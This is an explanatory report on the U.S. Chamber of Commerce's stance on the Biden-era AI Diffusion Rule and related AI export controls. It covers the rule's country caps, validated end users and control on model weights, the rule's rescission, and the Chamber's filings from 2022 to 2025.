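# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce on the AI Diffusion Rule and AI export controls

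## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The AI Diffusion Rule was a U.S. regulation on exports of advanced AI chips and the most powerful AI models. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule would have required companies to get the government's permission to export these chips to any country, with broad exemptions for close allies and a limit on how many chips most other countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to start complying.

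The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (the Chamber) is a private business lobby, separate from the government's Department of Commerce, which wrote the AI Diffusion Rule. The Chamber's *About Us* page lists small firms, local chambers, industry associations and global corporations among its members. In a description of itself that the voter-information group Vote Smart reproduces, the Chamber says it represents more than 3 million businesses before Congress, the White House, regulatory agencies and the courts. Its website, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce*, said its primary mission was "to win legislative victories for business on Capitol Hill". The Chamber does much of this work through comment letters to agencies about their rules, letters to members of Congress about pending bills, and public statements. The AI Diffusion Rule was the kind of rule the Chamber writes letters about,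 because it touched American chip makers, cloud companies and their customers in nearly every country.

### From controls on China to a worldwide rule

Export controls require a company to obtain a licence from its government before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, writes and enforces most of them. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to list controlled items, decide which destinations need a licence, and change its rules without consulting the public first. BIS also announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of approval, applicants can expect a licence unless officials find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they can expect a refusal unless they persuade officials to grant one.

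The preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), traces the policy to October 2022. That month the bureau began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It did so because it believed China's military and intelligence services would use AI for weapons design, battlefield planning and mass surveillance. A year later it extended the licence requirements to more countries of concern, and to sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in those countries. In October 2024 it created a faster route for exports to trusted data centres, and in December it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

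Those measures were based on the belief that even a few advanced chips were dangerous in the wrong hands. The Diffusion Rule was a response to a different concern, that very large numbers of chips could end up in countries that were not the target of the controls. BIS noted that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not import at home. Training the best AI models takes thousands of advanced chips working together, so whoever controls where large clusters are built has some control over who can build such models.

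The government said it feared that those models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, and improve military and surveillance systems. But BIS also conceded that foreign companies would find good uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American developers might need data centres abroad to stay ahead. It therefore sought to keep the largest clusters and the most advanced models in places where theft and resale looked unlikely, and to let most other trade continue. It argued that slowing the spread of each new generation would also give time to understand the risks and develop safeguards. BIS estimated that the added paperwork would come to about 800 submissions. Because the law let it skip advance notice, it prepared no analysis of the effect on small businesses.

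### Three groups of countries

The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, whether they were made in the United States or made abroad with American technology. It included exceptions, but how much a buyer benefited from them would have depended mostly on the buyer's country.

The rule gave the lightest treatment to the United States and 18 allies. The allies were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Companies based in this group could generally keep buying chips without a licence, but they had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

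At the other end stood Macau and the 22 countries under a U.S. arms embargo or similar restrictions, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's guide, lists by name. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are among them. For these the rule left the existing presumption of denial in place. (The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has since softened it for China and Macau, with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.)

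Every other country fell into a middle group. The group included India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, so neither NATO membership nor a close partnership with the United States was enough for allied treatment. The restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany still faced the rules for China.

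BIS capped purchases by each country in the middle group at 790 million total processing performance (TPP), its measure of chip computing power, for 2025 through 2027 combined. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. Applicants had to attach a real purchase order, and licences would generally last one year. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent, though no country had that status when the rule came out.

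Small orders would not have needed a licence. Each buyer outside the restricted countries could have received up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year this way, if it bought directly rather than through a distributor and its parent company was not based in a restricted country. A separate exception would have covered chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers.

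### What the caps meant in chips

TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform, in trillions per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because the industry customarily counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the speed on a data sheet usually includes it already. The worldwide requirement applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon was high enough.

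Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, is a convenient unit. Nvidia's data sheet lists the main version at 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero, and BIS does not count the resulting speedup. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, or 1,979 trillion, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* hardware page. Multiplying by 8 bits gives about 15,800 TPP per chip.

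A middle-group country's cap of 790 million, at 15,800 per H100, would have allowed 50,000 chips over three years, which matches Perkins Coie's estimate. With government assurances, the figure could reach 100,000. The small-order exception would have allowed each buyer about 1,700 H100s per year, which is quite generous for a university or a start-up. BIS planned to track each cap by adding up the chips it had licensed, so small orders would not have counted because they needed no licence. Thirty buyers using the full exception could have imported a second cap's worth of chips in a single year.

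The rule set its limits in computing power rather than number of chips, so newer, more powerful processors would have used them up faster. The country cap would have allowed only 25,000 chips twice as powerful as the H100.

### Validated end users

The caps applied to ordinary buyers. A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user, which BIS would vet once and then allow to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS said in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips going to validated companies would not count against the host country's cap. The 50,000-chip cap therefore limited only what a country could host without vetted companies, and BIS openly meant it to push buyers towards vetting.

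Universal status was open only to companies with headquarters in the allied group. One approval would have let such a company build data centres almost anywhere outside the restricted countries, subject to limits on where its computing power sat:

- no more than 25 percent of the total outside the allied group;
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it;
- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

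An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there. Because 70,000 is more than the default cap for a whole country, the company could have installed more chips in India than all of India's unvetted buyers together could have obtained under licence.

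National status was open to companies based anywhere outside the restricted countries, and it covered one country at a time. A company's allowance in each country rose from 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.064 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). BIS chose these amounts to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Several companies with national status could operate in the same country, each with a full allowance.

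Both kinds of status came with demanding conditions. Data centres had to meet the government's high-level security standard for cloud services, keep windows out of the server areas, and have either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies had to rid their supply chains of advanced chips and networking equipment from restricted countries and account for their own chips twice a year. They also needed separate permission to train models outside the allied group that exceeded the rule's threshold for advanced AI. A validated data centre in the Gulf could have run many AI services, but would have needed that permission to train the next leading closed model.

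### The control on model weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and more easily remove its developer's safeguards. Because weights are stored as a computer file, copies can spread widely after a single theft. The rule created the first export control specifically for model weights, covering models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

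BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's capability and acknowledged that better measures might emerge. The rule gives the example of a simple network with N weights, which needs about 6N operations for each piece of training data, or 6ND for D pieces. A model with a trillion weights would therefore reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion pieces of data. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because weaker models were already in use around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have been pointless. Officials expected models above the threshold to significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities.

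Companies headquartered in the allied group could have received such weights without a licence, and could have stored them in middle-group countries if the facility met the security conditions. BIS would have reviewed licence applications for everyone else with a presumption of denial. The control would also have covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules. It would not have restricted customers who used a model over the internet through an app or a programming interface, so a company in Brazil could still have bought access to a model even if it could not obtain the weights.

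The control applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt regardless of size. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones, and thought their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the moment. It promised to keep monitoring them.

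The rule exempted open models that someone had trained further, up to a set amount of extra training. The preamble set this limit at 2 × 10^25 operations, but the regulatory text set it at 2.5 × 10^25. In both versions, the limit was instead a quarter of the training needed to match the best open model if that was higher. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model, since there would be little reason to steal them. A stronger open release from any country, including China, would therefore have loosened the control on American closed models.

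### When the rule took effect

The Diffusion Rule was an interim final rule, which has legal force before the public has commented on it. BIS released it on 13 January 2025, the day it took effect, and the Federal Register published the official version on 15 January. Companies could use some of the new exceptions immediately. They had until 15 May 2025, also the deadline for comments, to comply with the rule's obligations, and until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions.

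The May date had no practical effect. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, and said it would publish a formal notice of rescission. But CustomsMobile, a site that reprints trade regulations, still showed the 25, 7 and 50 percent limits in the federal code on 26 August 2026.

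## The response to the rule and its rescission in May 2025

Technology trade associations began campaigning against the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS released it. The Chamber signed neither of their joint letters opposing the rule. It has no known public statement for or against the rule, although it published several documents in early 2025 that would be expected to include one.

### What the Chamber said

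A list of January 2025 articles from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce includes objections to the outgoing Biden administration's policies on energy production, hydrogen tax credits and consumer debt, but none of the titles mention the Diffusion Rule. No Chamber comment to BIS on the rule has turned up either.

On 29 January, two weeks after the rule's official publication, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce set out its agenda for the year in *CTEC 2025 Technology Priorities* (2025). It asked for more computing capacity for American AI, light regulation of open-source models, and the removal of "nonessential regulatory impediments" to the supply of semiconductors. It also told agencies not to "shoehorn existing authorities like national security laws" into regulating other issues. This warning was about domestic policy, so it wasn't directed at BIS's Diffusion Rule, which covered exports.

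The U.S.-India Business Council, which belongs to the Chamber, had a more obvious reason to complain, because India was one of the countries whose purchases the rule would have capped. Yet in its January recommendations to the new administration, USIBC (2025) proposed joint AI research, a public-private AI council and faster visas for engineers. It mentioned export controls only under defence cooperation, where it wanted both governments to consider streamlining them.

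The Chamber came closest to the subject on 12 March, when it and 13 other organisations signed the *Multi association letter to President Trump on international AI priorities* (2025) from the National Foreign Trade Council, another business lobby. They called "access to compute" (computing power) critically important so that American companies could meet demand in developing nations and those countries would not turn to Chinese providers. Opponents of the Diffusion Rule were making much the same argument, and five of the Chamber's co-signatories had already signed letters against the rule. But the signatories did not mention the rule or export controls. The obstacles they listed were all foreign, such as European AI regulation and laws that keep data inside a country's borders.

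Two days later the Chamber answered the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, a national strategy that came out in July. The introduction to its letter, *USCC AI Action Plan 31425* (2025), quoted Vice President Vance on the dangers of overregulation and reported that the share of small businesses using generative AI had almost doubled in a year, to 40 percent. According to the American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a think tank's digest of the responses, the Chamber, like Google, wanted export controls to protect security without hampering American companies, and it also wanted a modernised BIS with enough resources to oversee the AI supply chain and stop smuggling.

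Those views are consistent with wanting either to repeal the rule or to repair it. The American Action Forum did not attribute an opinion of the rule to the Chamber, but it summarized the letter's passage on export controls in only two sentences and may have omitted an opinion that the letter expressed.

### The associations' campaign

On 20 December 2024, five technology associations wrote to the White House about the rule they had heard was coming (SIIA, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework*, 2024). On 13 January 2025, the day BIS released the rule, six associations asked President Biden to stop issuing last-minute regulations (NFTC, *Export Controls Rulemaking*, 2025). The table shows who signed each letter and who later joined the Chamber in the March letter on AI policy abroad.

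| Association | Against the rule, December 2024 | Against the rule, January 2025 | AI policy abroad, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Yes | | Yes |
| Information Technology Industry Council | Yes | Yes | |
| National Association of Manufacturers | | Yes | Yes |
| National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC) | | Yes | Yes |
| SEMI | | Yes | |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Yes | Yes | |
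| Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council | | Yes | |
| Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) | Yes | | Yes |
| TechNet | Yes | | Yes |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | | | Yes |

The National Association of Manufacturers is the signatory most like the Chamber because it represents much more than the technology industry. Its signature shows that a general business lobby could oppose the rule publicly, but it is not evidence of what the Chamber thought.

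Some companies criticized the rule more bluntly than their associations did. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, called it "the Mother of All Regulations" for the cloud industry, according to ThePrint.

After Biden left office, the associations appealed to his successor with differing requests. TechNet (2025), a group of technology executives, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 20 March asking him to review the rule. It objected to the caps but wanted to keep the easier treatment of allies, the flexibility for small purchases and several of the new licence exceptions. Like the Chamber, it wanted more resources for BIS.

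The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the American chip industry's revenue, wanted the rule completely reconsidered. It filed its comments on 15 April, a month early, to give the new administration time to change the policy.

### Consultation before the rule

BIS wrote the rule without publishing a draft for comment. The law allowed this, but the six associations that wrote to Biden called it an "unprecedented abandonment of time-honored regulatory norms". In a separate statement, NFTC supported the rule's security aim but objected to the procedure.

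The associations that wrote in December also complained that the government had, as they understood it, classed the rule as not economically significant, even though the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold. That comparison is loose, because the threshold applies to a rule's yearly effect on the economy, not the size of the industry it regulates. The rule would probably have met the threshold anyway. Even at $10,000 a chip, far less than an H100 cost, 20,000 lost sales a year would have come to $200 million.

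The Semiconductor Industry Association provided the best evidence for the complaint by identifying problems that chip makers would surely have pointed out if BIS had shown them a draft. Chips pass through several countries as companies make and package them, and the association said the same computing power would count against the caps repeatedly. Some replacements for failed chips would also have counted against a country's cap. A new exception for manufacturers covered producing chips but not repairing them.

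One criticism TechNet made in March was out of date. It repeated the associations' December warning that exporters would need to add up worldwide sales, including their competitors', to know whether a cap was full. By then, the published rule had given BIS the job of tracking the country caps.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the rule's most prominent defender among AI companies, and its argument for acting quickly comes closest to answering the criticism about consultation. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on 29 April, Anthropic predicted AI systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It warned that any delay would give China time to smuggle in chips through third countries. By the same logic, a long public consultation would have alerted smugglers to the coming restrictions.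 But BIS gave companies four months before most obligations applied, so smugglers would have had advance notice even without a consultation.

### Relations with middle-group countries

In December the five associations predicted that countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East would see the caps as an American attempt to hold back their technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association added that the rule put "more than twenty" NATO allies in the middle group. The correct number is 19 of NATO's 32 members, since the United States and 12 others were in the allied group.

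The uniform cap would also have allowed India and Luxembourg 50,000 H100s each, or roughly one chip for every 13 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India.

The association warned that one giant cloud company could use up a whole country's allotment, but such a company would have had a strong reason to seek validated status, which would have exempted its chips from the limit. The association's argument about competition was better, because the vetting was demanding enough that it might have left the world's AI data centres to a few large American cloud companies, at the expense of smaller ones.

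The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that favours strong chip controls, partly agreed with the critics. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* accepted that overly broad or complex rules can strain cooperation with other countries, and looked forward to a "strong, streamlined successor". But IAPS also wanted importing countries, including allies, to uphold American controls or face strict import limits, because smugglers had already moved large numbers of restricted chips into China. Anthropic made the same point about third countries. If they are right, a rule that exempted every friendly government would have left the smuggling routes open.

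Partners and allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS never enforced the caps, so no one can know whether any of them would have turned away from the United States.

### Sales lost to Chinese suppliers

All the opponents feared that customers who could not buy enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected this even if the Chinese products were worse, because buyers would come to see the United States as unreliable. It cited the overseas expansion of Alibaba's cloud business and a new Huawei data centre in Egypt. Both examples date from before companies had to comply with the rule, so they show that Chinese companies were looking for customers abroad, but not that a cap on American chips would have helped them find more.

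Anthropic replied that China had little to sell. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Nvidia had improved on its 2020 chip by 167 percent on this measure, while Huawei had improved on its 2019 chip by only 14 percent. About four in five of Huawei's earlier 910B chips came off the production line with defects. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, reportedly judged that the software for Chinese chips was years behind, and its founder had called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint.

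Other evidence makes Huawei look stronger. Anthropic conceded that Huawei's complete systems, which link many chips together, could match or beat Nvidia's, though they used much more power, which is less of a drawback where energy is cheap. IAPS cited reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had, despite sanctions, produced enough silicon for Huawei to build a million Ascend 910Cs. Anthropic put the chip's speed at 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 12,480. A million chips would have equalled the combined caps of about 16 countries.

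China probably could not have spared many of those chips. Anthropic said that Chinese labs were stockpiling and smuggling American chips to keep up, and companies that short of computing power would presumably have taken most of what Huawei made. For 2025 to 2027, the years the caps covered, the defenders seem to have the better argument. The associations are more persuasive about later years. A government that cannot get enough American chips has a reason to pay for an alternative, and Huawei's output in 2025 is weak evidence of what that alternative could look like in 2030.

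Anthropic also doubted that selling more chips abroad was good for the United States. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and Anthropic expected AI data centres to move overseas as well without strong controls. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a cap on exports to Brazil mostly shifts sales to other customers, perhaps in Texas, but otherwise those sales are lost. The two sides also had different interests, since the semiconductor association's members sell chips and Anthropic needs them to train and run its models.

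### The announcement of May 2025

BIS announced the end of the rule two days before companies had to comply. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalise the rescission and, later, a replacement.

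The Commerce Department "initiated" a rescission in the PDF version of its press release, dated 12 May, and "announced" one in the web version, dated 13 May. Neither version repealed the rule, because BIS can remove a regulation only by issuing another.

BIS published three pieces of guidance at the same time, which the law firm Reed Smith (2025) explained to its clients:

- **Huawei chips.** BIS presumed that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had been developed or produced in breach of American export controls. Anyone who used, transferred or serviced them without permission risked penalties.
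- **Training AI models.** Companies might need a licence to supply advanced chips, or to help with training on them, if the resulting model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another embargoed country. This applied to rented computing power too.
- **Diversion.** BIS listed warning signs that a buyer might be passing chips on, such as sudden jumps in orders or a residential address. It also called for extra scrutiny of data centres that could run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips.

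The Huawei guidance bears directly on the fear of losing sales to China, because it made buying the leading Chinese chips legally risky.

BIS's stated reasons overlap with what the associations had told it, which is some evidence that their campaign mattered. No similar evidence links the Chamber to the decision, and it has no known public reaction to the announcement. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July, the Chamber praised it in *U.S. Chamber Commends White House AI Action Plan*. A week later, Michael Richards, a policy director at the Chamber, wrote that the plan reflected many core principles from the March letter (Richards, 2025). He was taking some credit for the plan, which came out two months after BIS dropped the rule. The Chamber next addressed AI exports in December, in its *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025).

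### Eighteen months until the formal rescission

BIS did not send the promised final rule to the White House for review until 26 February 2026, and it withdrew the rule on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had said the rule would rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and replace it with a more streamlined framework.

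Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Commerce Department argued that it had only described how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, published on 12 May 2026. It accepted that the rescission was only a plan, but held that an order to ignore the whole rule changed companies' rights and obligations, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

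The Diffusion Rule was still law after the decision, and the order not to enforce it had not gone through the required procedure. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation.

BIS finally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, through another interim final rule that took effect the same day. A second law firm's account, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), confirms that the new rule formalised the rescission. It removed the control on model weights and several of the licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS kept the exception for chip manufacturers and the worldwide reach of its controls over chips made abroad with American technology.

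The new rule addresses some of the same problems more narrowly. It restores the earlier licence requirements for countries of concern and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass chips on. In those five countries, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. All five were in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, so the Trump administration has accepted part of the defenders' argument about third countries.

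The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Before the rule, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

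## The Chamber's filings on computing power, model weights and AI exports

The Chamber has made no known public statement on the Diffusion Rule, but it has commented extensively on most of what the rule covered. Between 2022 and 2025 it sent the Department of Commerce four letters on AI exports, open model weights and large computing clusters. Three predate the rule, and the fourth came seven months after BIS announced that it would drop the rule.

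### October 2022: AI export competitiveness

In August 2022 the International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce Department's export promotion agency, asked businesses what was holding back foreign sales of American AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) replied on 17 October, mostly with complaints about other governments. It objected to laws that require companies to store data within a country, and to European lawmakers who wanted to class more uses of AI as "high risk". It mainly proposed a digital trade agreement among several countries that would guarantee the free movement of data. It argued that small firms had the most to gain, since they make up 98 percent of the nearly 300,000 American companies that export.

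One short paragraph of the letter covered export controls. The Chamber wanted officials to work with industry on "narrowly tailored export controls to avoid unduly restricting trade". It also said Washington should coordinate any new controls with like-minded countries, specify them objectively, keep them consistent with existing regulations and prevent them from obstructing international standards. Elsewhere in the letter, it said foreign sales mattered so much because technology companies design one product for many markets, and a leading position in those markets helps pay for research.

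The Chamber discussed a planned screening system for American investment abroad and welcomed the Biden administration's stated aim of limiting it to the kinds of AI that affect national security. It did not mention the first controls on advanced AI chips for China, which BIS had imposed the same month.

The Diffusion Rule would have met some of these conditions better than others. Its thresholds were objective, since anyone can calculate a chip's TPP from the formula. But a licence requirement for every country is hard to call narrowly tailored, and the protests from partners and allies suggest that Washington had not coordinated it well with them.

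### March 2024: open model weights

In February 2024 another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked for comments on powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) mostly defended these models. It argued that open models let more developers build new products, and that outsiders who can inspect a model find and fix its flaws sooner. It told NTIA to rely on "sound science and not unsubstantiated concerns".

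The Chamber also wanted NTIA to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. By this test, a model that explains how to pick a lock is of little concern if a library book explains it just as well. BIS later used similar reasoning when it left weaker models out of the Diffusion Rule because comparable ones were already in use around the world.

The Chamber objected to judging a model's risk by computing power and preferred benchmarks and evaluations, which test what a model can do. Its wording was muddled, because it referred to operations per second, which measure hardware speed, whereas the government's thresholds for models count the total operations used in training. The objection still has some force, because a developer with better methods can get a more capable model out of the same amount of computation. But benchmarks can't be run before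 a model is trained, while a developer knows in advance roughly how much computation it will use, so a regulator that wants a warning before training starts has little else to measure. Ten months after the Chamber's letter, BIS used training computation in the Diffusion Rule, setting the control on model weights at 10^26 operations.

The Chamber said in the letter that developers could have valid reasons to keep their code, data or weights private, and it did not argue that every model should be open. It also complained that businesses could provide only limited comments because NTIA had refused a request from the Chamber and other associations for another 60 days.

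### October 2024: reporting large models and clusters

The third letter concerned a BIS proposal to make American companies tell the government about their largest models and computing clusters. BIS published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It carried out Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. BIS wanted to know whether the best models were reliable and secure enough for military use, and whether they could help enemies develop weapons or launch cyberattacks.

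A company would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring or building a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with connections between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The second threshold equals about 50,000 H100 chips running at their peak speed for 8-bit numbers. The Diffusion Rule would have let a whole middle-group country buy roughly that many under licence. At peak speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so a month is more realistic.

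Notifications would have been due every quarter. BIS would then have sent the company questions about its training activities, who held the model weights, how it protected them from theft, and what it found in red-team tests, in which people look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. The company would have had 30 days to answer these questions and seven days to answer any follow-ups. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

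The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) responded on 11 October, the last day for comments. It mainly asked for one report a year instead of four. It said each report would need work from the people who run the computers, build the models, test them and forecast customer demand, as well as from lawyers. The Chamber did not oppose reporting itself, dispute BIS's legal authority or repeat its objection to thresholds based on computing power.

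BIS had estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for zero to 15 companies. The Chamber divided 5,000 by 15 and concluded that BIS expected each company to spend at most 333 hours on its four reports. But 333 hours is the lowest average, because 15 was the highest number of companies. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours. The Chamber's members said the estimate was too low, although the Chamber offered no figure of its own. The members may well have been right, since 333 hours is about 83 hours per report, or two weeks' work for one person, which is not much for a document that needs input from half a dozen teams.

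Annual reports would have had a serious drawback, though, because companies only had to describe their plans for the next six months. If they had reported each January, BIS might not have heard about a training run that began in August until long after it had finished. BIS could have asked for plans a full year ahead, but companies would have had to guess more.

The Chamber also asked for clearer instructions and for confidentiality. For example, it asked whether a company would have to keep reporting the same cluster every quarter. The proposal already partly met both requests, since companies with no changes could send a notice saying so, and the Defense Production Act restricts the release of what they submit.

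BIS had not finalised the proposal by mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office in January 2025, and no final version of the reporting rule appears to have been published since.

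### July 2025: the AI Action Plan

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) applauded the White House's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, the day it was released. Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, praised the plan's proposals on state AI laws, building permits, energy and "U.S. leadership in AI diplomacy", but did not mention export controls.

In its plan, the White House called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security", as quoted in *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, a letter to Congress from the Foundation for American Innovation. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the White House told the Commerce Department to look into chips that can verify their own location, watch more closely how buyers use chips in countries where diversion is likely, and write new controls on parts for chip-making machines.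 Allies that sold China what American companies could not might also face tariffs.

The plan also called for selling complete packages of American AI to allies, which is probably what Bradley meant by diplomacy. He praised the plan as a whole, so his praise is weak evidence that the Chamber supported any particular control in it.

### December 2025: the American AI Exports Program

The sales half of the plan became the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump set up through Executive Order 14320. Under it, consortia of companies offer foreign buyers a "full stack" of American technology, from chips and data systems to models, security and applications, and the government helps promote it. ITA asked for comments on the program's design in the Federal Register (2025) on 28 October. A later notice in the Federal Register (2025) moved the deadline to 13 December, and the Chamber published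 its comments on 11 December.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepted the purpose of export controls more plainly in this letter than in the other three. It warned that foreign adversaries were still trying to evade American AI controls, and wanted the programme to favour "reliable partners" and keep the technology from adversaries. It also asked for a regime "without excessive restrictions on beneficial U.S. business activity", but did not say which restrictions it considered excessive.

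Most of the letter was about how to sell more. The Chamber wanted requirements for American-made content to be "limited – if incorporated at all". It gave no reason, but a plausible one is that TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a strict requirement could have excluded the products the programme was meant to sell. The Chamber also suggested that companies from allied countries could join the consortia, introduce American firms to markets where they had no contacts, and perhaps bring development finance from their own governments.

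The Chamber criticised data-localisation laws most harshly, as it had in 2022. It wrote that these laws "often masquerade as privacy protections" and could make American AI prohibitively expensive. Under them, a cloud company that could serve several countries from one data centre may have to build one in each country. The Chamber asked the government to resist such laws and to defend the agreement that lets companies move personal data from Europe to the United States.

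The Chamber also asked which federal finance programmes would support the exports. It recommended renewing the authority of the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that invests in developing countries. That authority had expired in October. The Chamber also asked for several competing suppliers within each consortium, and for the programme to include AI that runs on cars, wearable devices and factory machines as well as in data centres. These changes would have spread the business more widely.

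### Trusted partners and validated end users

The Chamber came closest to proposing an alternative to the Diffusion Rule when it suggested that the government certify "trusted partners". Certification would be based on compliance with export controls and security standards "and/or" on having U.S. subsidiaries that do substantial work for the American government or for operators of critical infrastructure. Under that wording, a company might have qualified through a federal contract alone. The Chamber also left unclear whether a trusted partner was a country or a company, although only a company could meet the second test.

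The Diffusion Rule's validated end users would also have had to pass security and compliance checks, but passing let them avoid the country caps. The Chamber proposed no caps, so its certificate would have been an invitation to join a sales campaign. The trusted partners it proposed would often have been sellers, whereas validated end users ran the data centres where the chips ended up. A Japanese company that helped an American cloud provider find customers in Vietnam, for example, could have been a trusted partner without ever owning a chip.

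The Chamber's version also had no equivalent of the rule's guard patrols, supply-chain checks or twice-yearly chip counts. But its version was only a few sentences in a letter, while the rule was a finished regulation, and the Chamber might have accepted such conditions if asked.

The International Trade Administration published the programme's rules in April 2026, in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. The rules match some of the Chamber's requests.

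| Subject | What the Chamber wanted | The rules of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American content | Little or no requirement | 51 percent of hardware value normally satisfies the test; less is not an automatic bar |
| Foreign companies | Trusted partners in the consortia | They may join, but an American company must lead |
| Certification | Criteria for trusted partners | No certificate; a ban on members from countries of concern |
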